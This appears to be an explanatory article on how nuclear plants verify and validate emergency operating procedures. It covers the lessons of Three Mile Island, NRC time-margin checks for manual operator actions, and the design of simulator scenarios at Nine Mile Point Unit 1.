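# Validating emergency operating procedures with simulators and real operators

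## What emergency procedures are and why they are tested

An emergency operating procedure (EOP) is a set of written instructions that a crew follows to return a plant to a safe state after an accident or a transient. A transient is any disturbance that moves the plant away from steady operation, such as a loss of cooling water. Pilots and surgical teams use similar emergency checklists, but much of the formal method for testing such documents comes from nuclear power. These procedures need testing because a crew may go a whole career without using some of them, and nobody can stage a real accident to try them out. In an emergency, the people reading them are also busy, under stress and possibly wrong about what has happened.

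EOPs are a small fraction of a plant's procedures. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Good practices with respect to the development and use of nuclear power plant procedures* (1998) gives 4,000 to 6,000 as an example of the number of procedures at one nuclear plant. A set of EOPs usually has fewer than 50 and sometimes consists of five large flowcharts. For less serious problems, operators use alarm procedures, which cover the response to a single alarm, and abnormal operating procedures, which cover a reading that has drifted out of its normal range and could get worse.

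### The crew and the document

For planning purposes, the IAEA assumes a control room crew of six: a shift supervisor, two senior reactor operators and three operators. Crew sizes and titles vary between countries and plants. Commonly, one senior operator holds the procedure and reads each step aloud, the operators at the panels check the instrument or move the control and report back, and the supervisor stays away from the controls to keep an overview. Other staff operate valves and switches outside the control room.

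An EOP begins with its entry conditions, the readings or events that require the crew to open it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines when EOPs apply in *Operating and Emergency Operating Procedures* (2014), a draft chapter of its review plan for new plants. EOPs are for transients and accidents that push the plant past the setpoints at which automatic systems shut down the reactor or start the emergency equipment.

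The immediate actions come next. Operators know these steps by heart and perform them before anyone reads the procedure. The procedure that many pressurized water reactors use after an automatic shutdown has four. The crew checks that the reactor has shut down, that the turbine has stopped, that the emergency electrical supply is live, and whether emergency cooling has started or needs to start. The crew then reads and carries out the later steps one at a time to bring the plant to a stable condition.

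Many EOPs set out their steps in two columns. The left column gives the action and what the crew should then see. The right column, headed "response not obtained", gives what to do if they don't see it. For the step "verify reactor trip" (a trip is a rapid shutdown), the left column lists signs of success, such as control rods fully inserted and neutron readings falling. If these signs are missing, the operator follows the right column and trips the reactor by hand. If that fails too, the operator goes to a separate procedure for a reactor that will not shut down. This jump to another procedure is called a transition. Writers can easily make mistakes in transitions, and the IAEA checklist for procedure reviewers includes a question about whether the cross-references could send a reader round an endless loop.

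Cautions appear before the step they apply to, so that operators read them before acting. A typical caution is that if outside power fails after the crew has reset the emergency cooling signal, someone may have to restart the pumps by hand.

### Three Mile Island

Before 1979, emergency procedures were largely event-based. A plant had one procedure for a broken steam pipe, another for a loss of coolant, and so on, so a crew had to diagnose the accident before they could use the right one. The accident at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 showed how badly this approach can fail.

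The unit was a pressurized water reactor, in which water at high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators. A tank called the pressurizer, which holds both water and steam, keeps the pressure steady. Early in the transient, a relief valve on the pressurizer opened and then failed to close. According to the NRC, the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument measured how much water stood over the core, because the vessel is always full in normal operation. The crew instead relied on the water level in the pressurizer, assuming that if it held enough water, the rest of the system did too.

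The assumption fails for this leak. Coolant leaves through the top of the pressurizer and the pressure falls, so water elsewhere in the system boils. The steam pushes liquid up into the pressurizer, so the water level there can rise while the system empties.

The crew therefore saw what looked like too much water. Operators had learned to fear a full pressurizer, which has no steam left to cushion changes in pressure. According to the NRC account, the crew cut back the emergency cooling water that was keeping the core covered. They had also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate as the pressure dropped. The water level fell and exposed the core, and about half of the core melted.

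The operators had a procedure for loss of coolant, but it was of little use because they did not believe they were losing coolant. The President's Commission, which President Carter appointed to investigate, found that the procedures for loss-of-coolant accidents and for pressurizer operation were inadequate and could cause confusion or incorrect action. In September 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, and the pressurizer level had risen there too. The Commission concluded that both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had disregarded several earlier warnings that operators needed clear instructions for events of this kind.

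Earlier procedures had also not covered emergencies that were less severe but more likely, and the action plan that the NRC published after Three Mile Island called for procedures that did. A stuck valve fits that description much better than a large pipe breaking in two.

### Watching symptoms

The main remedy was the symptom-based procedure, which a crew enters and follows based on measured conditions, without needing to diagnose the accident first. NUREG-0899, the NRC's 1982 guide to writing EOPs, uses the term "function-oriented", and French engineers say "state-based". The IAEA gives the example of a leak, where the operator responds to the loss of coolant inventory and identifies the accident later.

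The crew monitors coolant inventory, which is the amount of water still around the core, and heat removal, which is whether anything is carrying the core's heat away. For inventory, operators check the water level and the subcooling margin, the number of degrees by which the coolant is below its boiling point. If the margin vanishes or the level drops too far, they start the injection pumps, and if a pump fails to start, they follow the alternative in the procedure's right-hand column. For heat removal, they check that the steam generators are receiving water and restore the supply if they are not. They may cut back injection only when the margin, the level and the heat removal all meet stated values. The crew can take these steps without knowing whether the water is leaving through a cracked pipe, a worn pump seal or a stuck valve.

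A rule like this would have forbidden the critical mistake at Three Mile Island. Boiling water has no subcooling margin, so the crew would not have been allowed to cut the flow, no matter how high the pressurizer level was.

Because several symptoms may appear together, symptom-based EOPs rank actions by the threat to the three barriers that contain radioactive material: the fuel's metal cladding, the boundary of the cooling system, and the containment building. A crew member uses short decision trees to check the critical safety functions, the few conditions that keep those barriers intact. The IAEA reproduces the tree for keeping the nuclear reaction shut down. The crew member first checks whether power is below 5 per cent, then whether neutron readings are falling on two instruments with greater sensitivity. The results place the plant in a grade from normal to major violation, and at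 the worse grades the crew turns to a procedure for restoring that function. The emergency procedures for the French N4 reactors likewise require operators to establish only that they are in an emergency and how serious it is, on a four-level scale.

Symptom-based procedures have drawbacks. They take more analysis and labour to write and maintain, and they depend more heavily on operators having a second method when the first one fails. The crew must still diagnose some leaks specifically to respond correctly, such as those where coolant escapes by a path that bypasses the containment building. The procedures also rely less on the crew's diagnosis and more on the plant's instruments. A procedure that judged coolant inventory by pressurizer level alone would have failed at Three Mile Island whatever its format. The IAEA accordingly lists vessel level gauges and subcooling monitors among the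 equipment that a plant may have to add before it can adopt the new procedures.

Event-based procedures are still used partly because they lead directly to the best actions for an accident, in fewer steps, if operators diagnose it quickly and correctly. They also suit a reactor that is already shut down, perhaps with its vessel open, where a wide range of readings can be acceptable. They work badly for an accident they don't cover, or for two accidents at once, because they typically don't link to one another and assume that every action will work.

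Some plants combine event-based and symptom-based procedures. In the integrated approach that the IAEA describes, the operator at the controls follows an event-based procedure while a colleague monitors the plant with a symptom-based one. The drawback is that two procedures are open at once. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues describe a related scheme at Canada's Point Lepreau station in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*. It has one track for upsets whose cause the crew recognizes and for which a specific procedure exists, and another for upsets the crew cannot identify.

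### From accident analysis to the page

An operator reading step 14 has to trust that somebody worked out why step 14 is there. That reasoning passes through several hands.

Emergency procedures start with accident analysis. Engineers calculate how temperatures, pressures and water levels would develop in a range of severe cases, chosen so that they also cover milder accidents. According to the IAEA, the analysis for symptom-based procedures is meant to show that one set of actions for each safety function is enough to meet the worst challenge to that function.

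Reactor manufacturers and groups of plant owners use the analysis to write generic technical guidelines, which give the strategy for a whole family of reactors. After Three Mile Island, the NRC approved four sets, for plants by Westinghouse, Combustion Engineering, Babcock & Wilcox and General Electric. A committee of the owners' group maintains the guidelines for boiling water reactors, the General Electric type. Nuclear Engineering International reports that its members are utility experts in operation, engineering, severe accidents and emergency response. The committee does not limit its guidelines to the accidents that risk assessments or computer codes identify, so they also cover sequences with a very small calculated probability. This is consistent with deriving procedures from analysis if the calculations are used to support the actions and nobody treats them as a complete list of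 what can go wrong.

Each plant then adapts the generic guideline to its own pumps, valves and instruments, which differ from those at other plants. The NRC expects an applicant to identify every significant deviation from the generic version and justify it on engineering grounds. Procedure writers then convert the plant-specific guideline into EOPs, using a writer's guide that fixes the format, the vocabulary and the form of an action step. The plant submits the guideline and the writer's guide to the regulator in one package, along with descriptions of how it will verify and validate the procedures and train its operators.

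Two American examples show how plants turn a reactor vendor's guidelines into their own procedures. Northern States Power Company's *Emergency Operating Procedures Generation Package* (1983) commits the Prairie Island plant to drafting its procedures from the Westinghouse guidelines of July 1982 and revising them whenever Westinghouse revises the guidelines. According to a document by the contractor General Physics Corporation, Vermont Yankee's writing team started with the General Electric guidelines and their background information, along with the plant's own safety analysis report and writer's guide.

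Errors can enter at every handover. A writer can copy a pressure limit wrongly, or keep a step for a pump that this plant doesn't have. A sentence that was clear to the engineer who wrote it can confuse the operator. Reading the procedure will reveal only some of these errors.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a procedure agrees with its technical basis and writing rules. Validation checks that its intended users can carry it out in realistic conditions, and that it then works. Suppose a step has an operator adjust a valve until the flow reaches a certain value. The value matches the analysis and the wording follows the writer's guide, so the step passes verification. But the flow gauge is on a panel behind the operator, who cannot see it while turning the control. A crew would find this problem within a minute, though a reviewer at a desk could easily miss it.

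Official documents differ on how to distinguish verification from validation. The IAEA defines verification as determining whether a procedure is administratively and technically correct, and validation as making sure that it is usable and functions as intended. In the NRC's 2014 draft, verification also includes showing that plant staff can complete the procedure satisfactorily, by walking through it in the plant or on a simulator, while validation tests the whole system on the plant simulator. NUREG-0899, the 1982 guide, listed six objectives for verification and validation together, without distinguishing between them.

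The forms that reviewers fill in also blur the line between verification and validation. The IAEA prints two sample checklists for a plant's most important procedures, one with 58 questions for verification and one with 20 for validation. About a dozen of the validation questions repeat verification questions almost word for word, including one on whether the procedure's number identifies the right group of users. None of the 20 covers whether the users finished the task or whether the plant ended up safe. The validation form has a space for the type of validation, with a simulator among the options, so a plant could use the form alongside a proper trial. But a plant that only answered the questions would have a validation record with very little evidence of how the procedure works in use.

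For most EOPs, only a full-scope simulator can provide the realistic conditions needed for testing. The simulator replicates the plant's control room, with the same panels, alarms and displays in the same places. A computer model of the whole plant calculates in real time what every instrument should show. An instructor can simulate a stuck valve or a leaking pipe, and the readings then respond to both the fault and the crew's actions. If the crew fails to prevent core damage in the simulation, they can repeat the exercise the same day. The accuracy of the model limits how reliable the results can be.

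Validation is a small part of the work of introducing new EOPs. The IAEA estimated the person-hours a Soviet-designed plant would need to adopt 50 symptom-based procedures. Verification would take 2,400, with six people spending eight hours on each procedure. Validation would take 2,200, with a team of eleven (the six-person crew, an engineer, a procedure writer, an instructor, a simulator operator and a leader) spending four hours on each. Training the plant's six crews would take 19,200. The listed items add up to 39,940 hours, but the printed total of 38,980 seems to omit the 960 hours for regulatory approval. Validation is between 5 and 6 per cent of the total. The estimate covers only one crew trying the procedures, with a note that several crews would be preferable.

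## Choosing a test for each thing that must be shown

With so few hours set aside for validation, a plant has to save them for the questions that cheaper checks can't answer. To find those questions, it helps to break "is this procedure any good?" into parts. The six objectives in section 3.3.5.1 of NUREG-0899 do this:

- The procedure is technically correct, meaning that it agrees with the technical guidelines and other documents behind it.
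- It follows the plant's writer's guide.
- It is usable, so operators can understand and follow it without confusion or delay.
- It matches the hardware. The controls and gauges in the text exist, have the same names in the plant, and work as described.
- It matches the staff, including the smallest crew that may be on duty and the training those people have.
- It is likely to work, meaning that a crew that follows it will bring the accident under control.

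A procedure can meet the other objectives and still not work. If the writer copies a wrong flow limit from the accident analysis, the procedure will fail in the accident even if it agrees with its sources, reads well and suits the panels and the crew.

Whether the procedure works is also the easiest objective to overlook in the paperwork. In the 2005 edition of its review plan, the NRC gives reviewers a model conclusion about a plant's verification and validation programme. The conclusion covers the other five objectives but omits this one. Notes in an appendix allow a plant to use the programme to address whether its procedures "will work", but a reviewer could sign the standard wording without a trial of the procedures, relying instead on the approved accident analysis.

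### What each method can show

Plants can choose from five main methods. In a desk review, someone compares the procedure with its source documents. In a walk-through, users go to the real equipment and point out or mimic each step. In a talk-through, they describe what they would do under conditions the evaluator states. On a full-scope simulator, a crew acts and sees the simulated plant respond. In computer analysis, an engineer calculates the plant's response without a crew, entering each operator action at an assumed time.

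| What the plant must show | Methods that can show it | What those methods miss |
|---|---|---|
| Technically correct | Desk review against the guidelines; computer analysis to check the guidelines themselves | Desk review passes on any mistake in the guidelines. Computer analysis is only as good as its model and assumptions. |
| Written to the guide | Desk review | A step can obey every rule of format and still confuse its reader. |
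| Usable | Talk-through; simulator | In a talk-through, the evaluator supplies the readings, so nobody has to find them. A simulator crew may know the procedure too well to stumble over bad wording. |
| Matched to the hardware | Walk-through in the control room and the plant | Nothing moves, so the operator never sees the equipment respond. |
| Matched to the staff | Simulator with the smallest permitted crew; walk-through for staff outside the control room | The crew in the trial may be better than the crew on duty in the accident. |
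| Likely to work | Simulator; computer analysis | Both cover only the accidents that someone chose to run. Computer analysis also assumes that operators do as the procedure says. |

According to NUREG-0899, only walk-throughs can adequately check whether a procedure matches the hardware, and showing that it works requires simulation. The other pairings in the table follow from what each method involves.

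A desk review can check many things at low cost. *Checklist for Evaluating Emergency Procedures Used in Nuclear Power Plants* (Brune and Weinstein, 1981) gives NRC inspectors 46 yes-or-no questions, and an inspector can answer 38 of them at a desk. Brune and Weinstein used 890 reports of operator errors at American plants between 1975 and 1978 to work out which kinds of error a better procedure could have prevented, and wrote their questions to target those.

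Two of the desk questions measure clarity numerically. Steps should contain no more than 1.5 actions on average, and at least 90 per cent of them should name the exact action, give limits as numbers and identify the equipment completely. These checks are useful for screening, but a procedure can pass both and still direct an operator to the wrong valve.

The other eight questions, which include many of the serious ones, need a walk-through with an experienced operator. Brune and Weinstein rate each question from A to D by how much a defect would be likely to affect the operator's performance. They judge that a defect rated A carries a moderate probability of error under low stress and a high probability under moderate stress. Ten of the 38 desk questions are rated A, compared with six of the eight walk-through questions. Those six cover the symptoms of the emergency, the automatic actions,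 the critical operator actions, their order, the time allowed for them and where the equipment is.

The walk-through also uses the operator's knowledge to find gaps in the text. The inspector watches for critical actions that the operator performs even though the procedure doesn't mention them. An expert may fill such a gap from habit without noticing, but an inspector who is following the text will see it. This check fails when the operator doesn't know about the missing action.

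Brune and Weinstein acknowledge that a walk-through has limits. Technical accuracy mostly needs engineering analysis, because an operator at a panel can't tell whether a pressure limit is right. They consider the level of detail the hardest property to evaluate. The right amount depends on what the readers already know, and groups of operators differ widely in their emergency training. A senior operator's judgment that the text is complete is therefore only partial evidence that it is detailed enough for a less experienced colleague.

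### Why hardware needs a walk-through

A full-scope simulator has the same panels as the control room, but it isn't enough to check that a procedure matches the plant's hardware. Some steps take place outside the control room, at valves and electrical cabinets that the simulator doesn't reproduce. The simulator can also be out of date. If the plant replaces a gauge or changes a label and nobody updates the simulator, a crew can complete the procedure perfectly on panels that differ from the real ones. Drawings go out of date in the same way, so a desk reviewer may confirm that the procedure agrees with the drawings when both are wrong about the plant.

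An operator who takes the procedure to the equipment quickly finds steps that are hard to carry out. The tag on a valve may not match the name on the page, or a gauge may read in per cent where the procedure gives a level in feet. The valve may be above head height with no ladder nearby. Sometimes a step is impossible, as some were at the H. B. Robinson plant in South Carolina.

### Why showing that it works needs simulation

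A walk-through does not change the state of the plant. The operator points to the switch for an injection pump and says that the pump is now running, but the level gauge still shows a normal level. The test therefore does not show whether the pump would have restored the water level, or whether the next reading would have led the crew to the right step.

In a real emergency, each action the crew takes changes the readings, and those readings determine what the crew does next. A convincing test must respond to the crew's actions in the same way. A full-scope simulator does this with people at the controls, so it can reveal when a crew misreads a step or makes a transition too late. But each run occupies a crew and a simulator, so a plant can do only a limited number.

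Computer analysis is much easier to repeat. An engineer can make the leak larger or delay the operator's action by five minutes and run the calculation again. For plants that write their own technical guidelines without a generic set, the NRC has its reviewers test the guidelines against scenarios with several failures at once and consider making their own calculations for selected accidents. The weakness of computer analysis is that the engineer has to assume what the operators do and when. A calculation can show that opening a valve at minute eight is soon enough, but showing that operators can open it by then requires timing a real crew.

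### Time available and time required

Some steps have a physical deadline. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published in October 2007 as NUREG-1852, explains how to check whether a crew can meet that deadline. It covers actions outside the control room during a fire, but the same arithmetic works for any step with a time limit.

The guidance came out of a dispute about fire barriers. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for safety equipment and for its backups. The NRC then required plants to protect such cables, for example with a barrier that could resist fire for three hours. In the early 1990s, Thermo-Lag, a barrier material that many plants used, turned out not to last as long as required. Some plants never replaced it and instead planned, without the NRC's prior approval, to send operators to work the equipment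 by hand. The NRC accepted that this could be safe under certain conditions, but because operators were now substituting for a fire barrier, it wanted evidence that they would reach the equipment in time.

The check compares the time available for an action with the time operators need to complete it. The time available runs from the first cue that the action is needed to the moment when harm follows if nobody has acted. Engineers calculate it with thermal-hydraulic analysis, which is also used in accident analysis.

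The time required is what the crew needs, and it has two parts. Diagnosis time covers examining the evidence and deciding to act. Implementation time covers fetching the procedure and any tools, travelling to the equipment, doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect. The difference between the time available and the time required is the time margin:

*time margin = time available − (diagnosis time + implementation time)*

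To estimate the time available, the analyst looks for the shortest time the accident could allow, since an overestimate would make an impossible action look possible. That means finding the worst moment for equipment to fail, which isn't always the earliest. The NRC gives the example of a diesel generator that loses its cooling water. If this happens before the generator is needed, the operators can leave it off and save it for later. If the generator is already running under load, it could fail within three minutes. Losing the feedwater that removes heat from the reactor, by contrast, is generally worse early on, before the system has carried away much heat.

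The starting point also depends on the kind of action. The crew takes a preventive action as soon as the fire procedure directs it, before any damage appears. A reactive action responds to a failure, such as a valve closing because of a damaged cable. For reactive actions, the analyst starts the clock at the worst moment for that failure to occur, which may be before the crew has located the fire. If it is reasonably possible that the fire will reach the equipment before the crew takes a preventive action, the NRC wants the time required to include correcting the damage by hand.

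### Timing the crew

The time required comes from a trial, which the NRC calls a demonstration. One established crew, chosen at random, performs the action with the fewest staff the plant may have on duty. The crew does as much of the control room part as possible on the training simulator, so it has to notice the fire from the instruments, find the right procedure and call for the people who will do the work. Evaluators time everything from the detection of the fire to the final check.

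A plant could easily get better results in a trial than it would in a real emergency, and much of the guidance is about preventing this. Nobody should gather the tools beforehand. If a valve's handwheel tends to be stiff, the plant should assume it will be stiff. The plant shouldn't choose only the most recently trained crews. If operators would have to wear breathing apparatus in a real fire, they should wear it in the trial, including while they talk to one another. Staff who normally work on the far side of the site should start from there.

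Operators can't turn certain valves while the reactor is running, so during validation they describe or mimic the action and someone estimates how long it would take. The NRC prefers times measured while the plant is shut down, when operators can actually turn the valves. If that isn't possible, it suggests collecting several independent estimates.

If the crew runs out of time, the plant can change the action, for example by storing the tools beside the valve or sending two people. It can also abandon the action and build the fire barrier. As a third option, the NRC allows the plant to argue that the calculation was too pessimistic and the crew has longer. This can be fair, because analysts often make deliberately harsh assumptions, such as that the fire destroys everything in a room at once. But it also lets a plant pass a failed trial without changing anything in the plant, so a reviewer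 has good reason to examine the new calculation closely.

### Feasible and reliable

A crew that completes an action within the time available has shown that it is feasible, even if two other attempts fail. The NRC calls an action reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions.

The guidance doesn't give a number for "high success rate" or require every crew to take part in the first trial. Instead, the plant has to show that its time margin is large enough to cover whatever the trial left out. In a real fire, a door may be locked, a radio may fail, or there may be smoke, water on the floor, fire hoses across the corridor and people shouting over the noise. Operators also differ in strength, memory and how well they cope with wearing a mask. The margin can be smaller if the trial is more realistic.

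Deciding how much extra time is enough takes judgement. In 2004, the NRC asked a panel of experts to work through example fires and estimate how much time each complication would add. Their estimates suggested a factor of two, so a crew that takes 15 minutes in the trial should have 30 minutes available. The NRC was then considering a formal rule on these actions but later abandoned it. It published the panel's work as an illustration and said that plants need not always show a factor of two.

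Harder cases need more analysis. A short justification is enough when the crew has several hours to perform a simple action well away from the fire. If the crew has only tens of minutes for a complicated action, the NRC accepts that this kind of pass-or-fail analysis may be unable to settle the matter.

### A worked example

This example uses a hypothetical plant and invented numbers. Emergency pumps draw 10,000 gallons a minute from a tank that holds 100,000 usable gallons, so the tank will be empty in 10 minutes. Before then, operators have to open valves outside the control room to connect the pumps to a second supply.

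In a timed trial, the crew takes 2 minutes to recognise that the tank is draining, 3 minutes to reach the valves and 4 minutes to open them and check the flow. The time required is 9 minutes, which leaves a time margin of 1 minute. The action is feasible. Small changes to the assumptions show how far it is from being reliable:

| Constructed case | Time available | Time required | Time margin |
|---|---|---|---|
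| As calculated and timed | 10 min | 9 min | 1 min |
| Crew one third slower | 10 min | 12 min | −2 min |
| Pumps draw 11,000 gallons a minute | 9.1 min | 9 min | about 5 seconds |
| Alarm sounds 1 minute after draining starts | 9 min | 9 min | none |

The slower crew fails by 2 minutes, and a crew only 12 per cent slower than the one in the trial would fail too. One locked door could cause that much delay. The late alarm matters because the time available starts with the cue, so water that drains away before the cue gives the crew no time to act.

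To meet the expert panel's factor of two, a plant would need 18 minutes, and therefore a tank with 180,000 usable gallons. Stationing an operator beside the valves would save the 3-minute journey and cut the time required to 6 minutes, but the factor of two would still call for 12. Rewriting the procedure or training the crew harder is unlikely to be enough, so the designers should consider valves that open automatically.

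### What current standards add

American standards on operator action times began as a way to decide whether an operator would have time to start a safety system or whether it had to start automatically. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, the 1984 standard set simple timing rules, with conservative margins, for making this decision in the early stages of design.

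Those rules were about design and had little to do with measuring crews. In an earlier edition of the standard, the American Nuclear Society described its time intervals as minimum values that the plant design had to provide before anyone could count on an operator to act. It said they were not meant as a basis for actual action times in procedures or training. A plant could therefore meet the standard without knowing how long its own crews took to act.

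The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. Its title drops the word "design", which was in the title of the 1994 edition. It covers time-limited manual actions associated with the accidents a plant must be able to withstand or with the terms of its licence. It sets out how to identify, calculate, validate, document and track the time requirements for these actions.

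Tracking the time margin matters because it can shrink even when the procedure stays the same. In the constructed example, a more powerful pump would empty the tank sooner, and a new security door on the way to the valves could use up the spare minute. The NRC recommends repeating the trial periodically for complex actions, partly to catch such changes.

The records for this work can be substantial. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation of its manual actions against NUREG-1852, is 98 pages long and had reached its ninth revision. It includes estimates of smoke detector response times, photographs of the equipment operators must work by hand, and sketch plans of the fire areas.

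## Building the simulated accidents

A simulator can reproduce many faults, singly or together, but a validation programme has time for only a few dozen runs. *Emergency Operating Procedure Validation Program Plan* (1986) shows how one plant chose its runs. The consultancy Operations Engineering, Inc. wrote the plan for Nine Mile Point Unit 1, a plant in New York State that was about to adopt symptom-based EOPs. The plan contains 25 scenarios, each with its own script.

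Unit 1 is a boiling water reactor, so the water boils in the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. The vessel sits in a sealed chamber called the drywell. If pressure in the vessel gets too high, relief valves send steam into the torus, a ring-shaped tank of water that condenses it. The drywell and torus together form the primary containment, and the building around them is the secondary containment.

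### From procedure to script

The consultants worked backwards, from the procedure to the accident:

1. List the main response paths through the EOPs, such as controlling the water level after a shutdown.
2. List the branch points and variations on each path.
3. List the special actions that a crew might need on each branch, such as using a backup pump.
4. Combine these into response patterns, each of which is one complete route through the procedures.
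5. At each decision point on a route, choose plant symptoms that leave the crew only one correct way to go.
6. Invent equipment failures that would produce those symptoms.
7. Write down what the crew should do at each key step, and choose an event to start the accident.
8. Run the finished script on the simulator to check that it produces the intended route.

In Scenario A7, for example, the consultants wanted a crew to reach the step for lowering the vessel's pressure by alternative means, which applies only when the relief valves can't lower it enough. The script cuts off the feedwater and disables the emergency condensers, which would otherwise remove heat. As the water level falls, the crew opens three relief valves, as the procedure directs. The instructor then closes all but one and tells the crew that the rest are inoperable, which leaves the alternative means as the only correct step.

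Each script is built around a route through the procedures, with a starting event chosen almost last to fit that route. This is an efficient way to find a confusing step or a wrong cross-reference, since the crew is certain to meet it. Because the accidents aren't chosen for their likelihood, the scripts are less useful for predicting how a crew would handle the ones the plant is most likely to have.

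The consultants also had five criteria for choosing scenarios. The set had to exercise every major section of the EOPs and include steps that call for operator judgement. It had to cover events that had long worried the industry, such as stuck-open relief valves and loss of feedwater. It also had to include any step that people had misread in earlier evaluations and range from simple to complicated. The simplest scenario is a failed feedwater controller. One of the hardest combines a stuck-open valve with the loss of all alternating-current power and every source of water for the core.

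| Group | Scenarios | What the crew has to do | Labelled as talk-throughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | Control water level and pressure in the reactor vessel | A8 |
| B | 6 | Respond when the reactor fails to shut down | None |
| C | 2 | Flood the vessel because nobody can tell how much water is in it | None |
| D | 6 | Control temperature, pressure and water level in the primary containment | D2, D4, D5, D6 |
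| E | 2 | Deal with leaks outside the primary containment | None |

### One scenario from start to finish

Scenario B3 begins at full power. The instructor has already loaded several faults. The control rods will not go in, one relief valve will stick once it opens, and the pumps for the containment sprays will not run.

Three minutes into the run, the instructor trips the turbine by simulating a worn bearing. The reactor should shut down automatically, but it doesn't. Pressure in the vessel rises, and the relief valve opens and stays open. Steam pours into the torus and heats the water there.

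The crew should enter EOP-3, the procedure for a reactor that fails to shut down. They try to shut it down by hand, turn the mode switch to "shutdown" and stop the recirculation pumps to lower the power. They then use a separate procedure with other ways of inserting the control rods, but none of these works in this scenario. Throughout, they must keep the water level between 53 and 95 inches on the gauge and the pressure below 1,080 psi.

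The next branch depends on the temperature of the torus. In two closely related scenarios, B2 and B5, the crew opens the containment procedure at 80°F. At 110°F they start to inject boron, which absorbs neutrons and stops the nuclear reaction. They also deliberately lower the water level in the vessel. With less water flowing through the core, more of it turns to steam, and the reaction slows. B3 calls for the same two actions. The spray pumps were probably disabled in the script to bring the crew to this point, since a crew that could cool the torus might never need the boron.

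The instructor then cuts both 115-kilovolt lines that bring in outside power, and the feedwater pumps stop. The crew was already holding the water level low and has now lost the normal means of controlling it. Core spray could replace the feedwater, but only at low pressure, so the crew has to depressurize the vessel.

They do this with step 2 of EOP-8. In the B4 script for that step, the crew first stops injecting water, then starts the emergency condensers, and then opens three relief valves. The crew stops injecting even though the level is low because the rods are still out, and a rush of cold water as the pressure fell could send the power back up. Once the pressure is low enough, the crew starts injecting again, using core spray in B3.

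By the end, the crew has used three EOPs, some at the same time, and has twice had to take an action that looks wrong when a reactor is short of water.

### What the crew could only talk through

The consultants wrote talk-through sequences for whatever the simulator couldn't reproduce. Five scenarios are labeled as talk-throughs, and three others (A9, C2 and E1) start as simulations and end as talk-throughs.

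In D6, a typical scenario, a large pipe breaks, the reactor shuts down and the crew responds on the panels. The instructor then freezes the simulator and reads out how high the water has risen, and the operators explain what they would do at each level.

The talk-throughs mostly cover one part of the procedures. Only D2 and D6 test the step for an abnormal water level in the torus, and both are talk-throughs. EOP-6, which deals with radioactive releases, comes up only at the end of D5, another talk-through. D5 was also unfinished. Its script has the instructor tell the crew the off-site release rate, but the word "later" appears in place of the number. So the plant used its weakest test on the procedures for some of its worst conditions. A validation record could correctly list EOP-6 as covered, but that entry would mean much less than the same entry for EOP-3.

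### Why nobody can test every path

A procedure with ten decision points and two possible answers at each has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different routes if every combination of answers is possible. The Nine Mile Point crew was scheduled for at most nine scenarios a day. At that pace, one crew would need 114 days to take every route once.

Even then, each route would have had only one version of the accident. With five leak sizes and four starting times, there would be 20,480 runs, which would take more than six years of working every day.

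Much smaller sets are possible if the tester settles for a weaker kind of coverage:

| What the runs must include (constructed example) | Fewest runs |
|---|---|
| Both answers at every decision | 2 |
| All four combinations of answers for every pair of decisions | 6 |
| Every complete route | 1,024 |

Two runs, one with every answer "yes" and one with every answer "no", would cover every branch and could reveal a step that is wrong in itself. Six carefully chosen runs could also reveal a step that fails because of one earlier decision. But three yes-or-no decisions have eight combinations, so six runs can't cover them all. B3 is a three-way combination of rods that won't go in, a hot torus and no feedwater.

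In real procedures, some branches rule out others, which reduces the number of routes. But a crew may also have several procedures open at once and repeat the same steps, which increases it. Operations Engineering, Inc. aimed only to cover all the major sections. The consultants kept track of the gaps and wrote scenario A8 to cover entries in one decision table that the other scenarios did not cover.

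### Choosing a sample

A plant that can simulate only a few of the possible accidents needs a reason to think it can learn something about the rest from them. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, published in 2012 as NUREG-0711, sets out how to choose them. It is a guide to reviewing control room designs, and the NRC reviews the validation of procedures separately. But it covers integrated system validation, in which a crew uses the displays, controls and procedures together, and which requires choosing scenarios in the same way.

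The NRC expects the sample to vary in three ways:

- **Plant conditions.** These include normal operations such as startup, failures of instruments and displays, and a range of transients and accidents. Some of the accidents should be worse than those the plant was built to withstand.
- **Tasks.** The sample should include the human actions that matter most to safety, tasks that have caused trouble before, and tasks that procedures don't fully cover.
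- **Circumstances that make errors more likely.** Examples are heavy workload, a sudden burst of alarms after a quiet spell, night shifts, noise and poor lighting.

Plants use a probabilistic risk assessment to find the actions and systems that matter most. It estimates how often combinations of equipment failure and human error would lead to an accident. If the total risk rises a lot when an analyst assumes that a system never works, that system belongs in the sample. One scenario can cover many of these actions and systems, so the number of runs stays manageable.

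O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, in *Integrated System Validation* (1997), explain why such a sample can support a conclusion about the plant. Testers have to infer from the trials what would happen in real operation. That inference is sound to the extent that the trials included the things that make performance vary. If darkness slows crews down and every trial took place in good light, testers can learn little from the results about how a crew would perform in the dark.

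The tester chooses accidents because they are important or difficult, rather than at random, so the share of simulator runs that go well isn't an estimate of the share of real accidents that would go well.

By the NRC's later standard, the Nine Mile Point scenarios vary widely in their equipment failures but very little in their starting conditions. Of the 25 scenarios, 24 start at full power and the other restarts partway through B2, so the set provides no evidence about how the procedures would work during startup, when the plant behaves differently. Only E2 starts with equipment out for maintenance.

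The NRC also wants each script to be detailed enough for testers to run it the same way every time. It should specify the plant's starting state, the time or reading that triggers each failure, the number of staff and the point at which the run ends. It should also contain prepared answers for the testers who play people outside the control room, though these won't cover every question operators ask.

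### When a simulator is good enough

Even a perfect script is useless if the simulator doesn't behave like the plant. The usual American standard for judging this is ANSI/ANS-3.5, which dates from 1979. According to the foreword of the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Power Plant Simulators for Use in Operator Training and Examination* (2009), simulators had become more important because plants were running so smoothly that operators had fewer chances to gain experience on the plants themselves.

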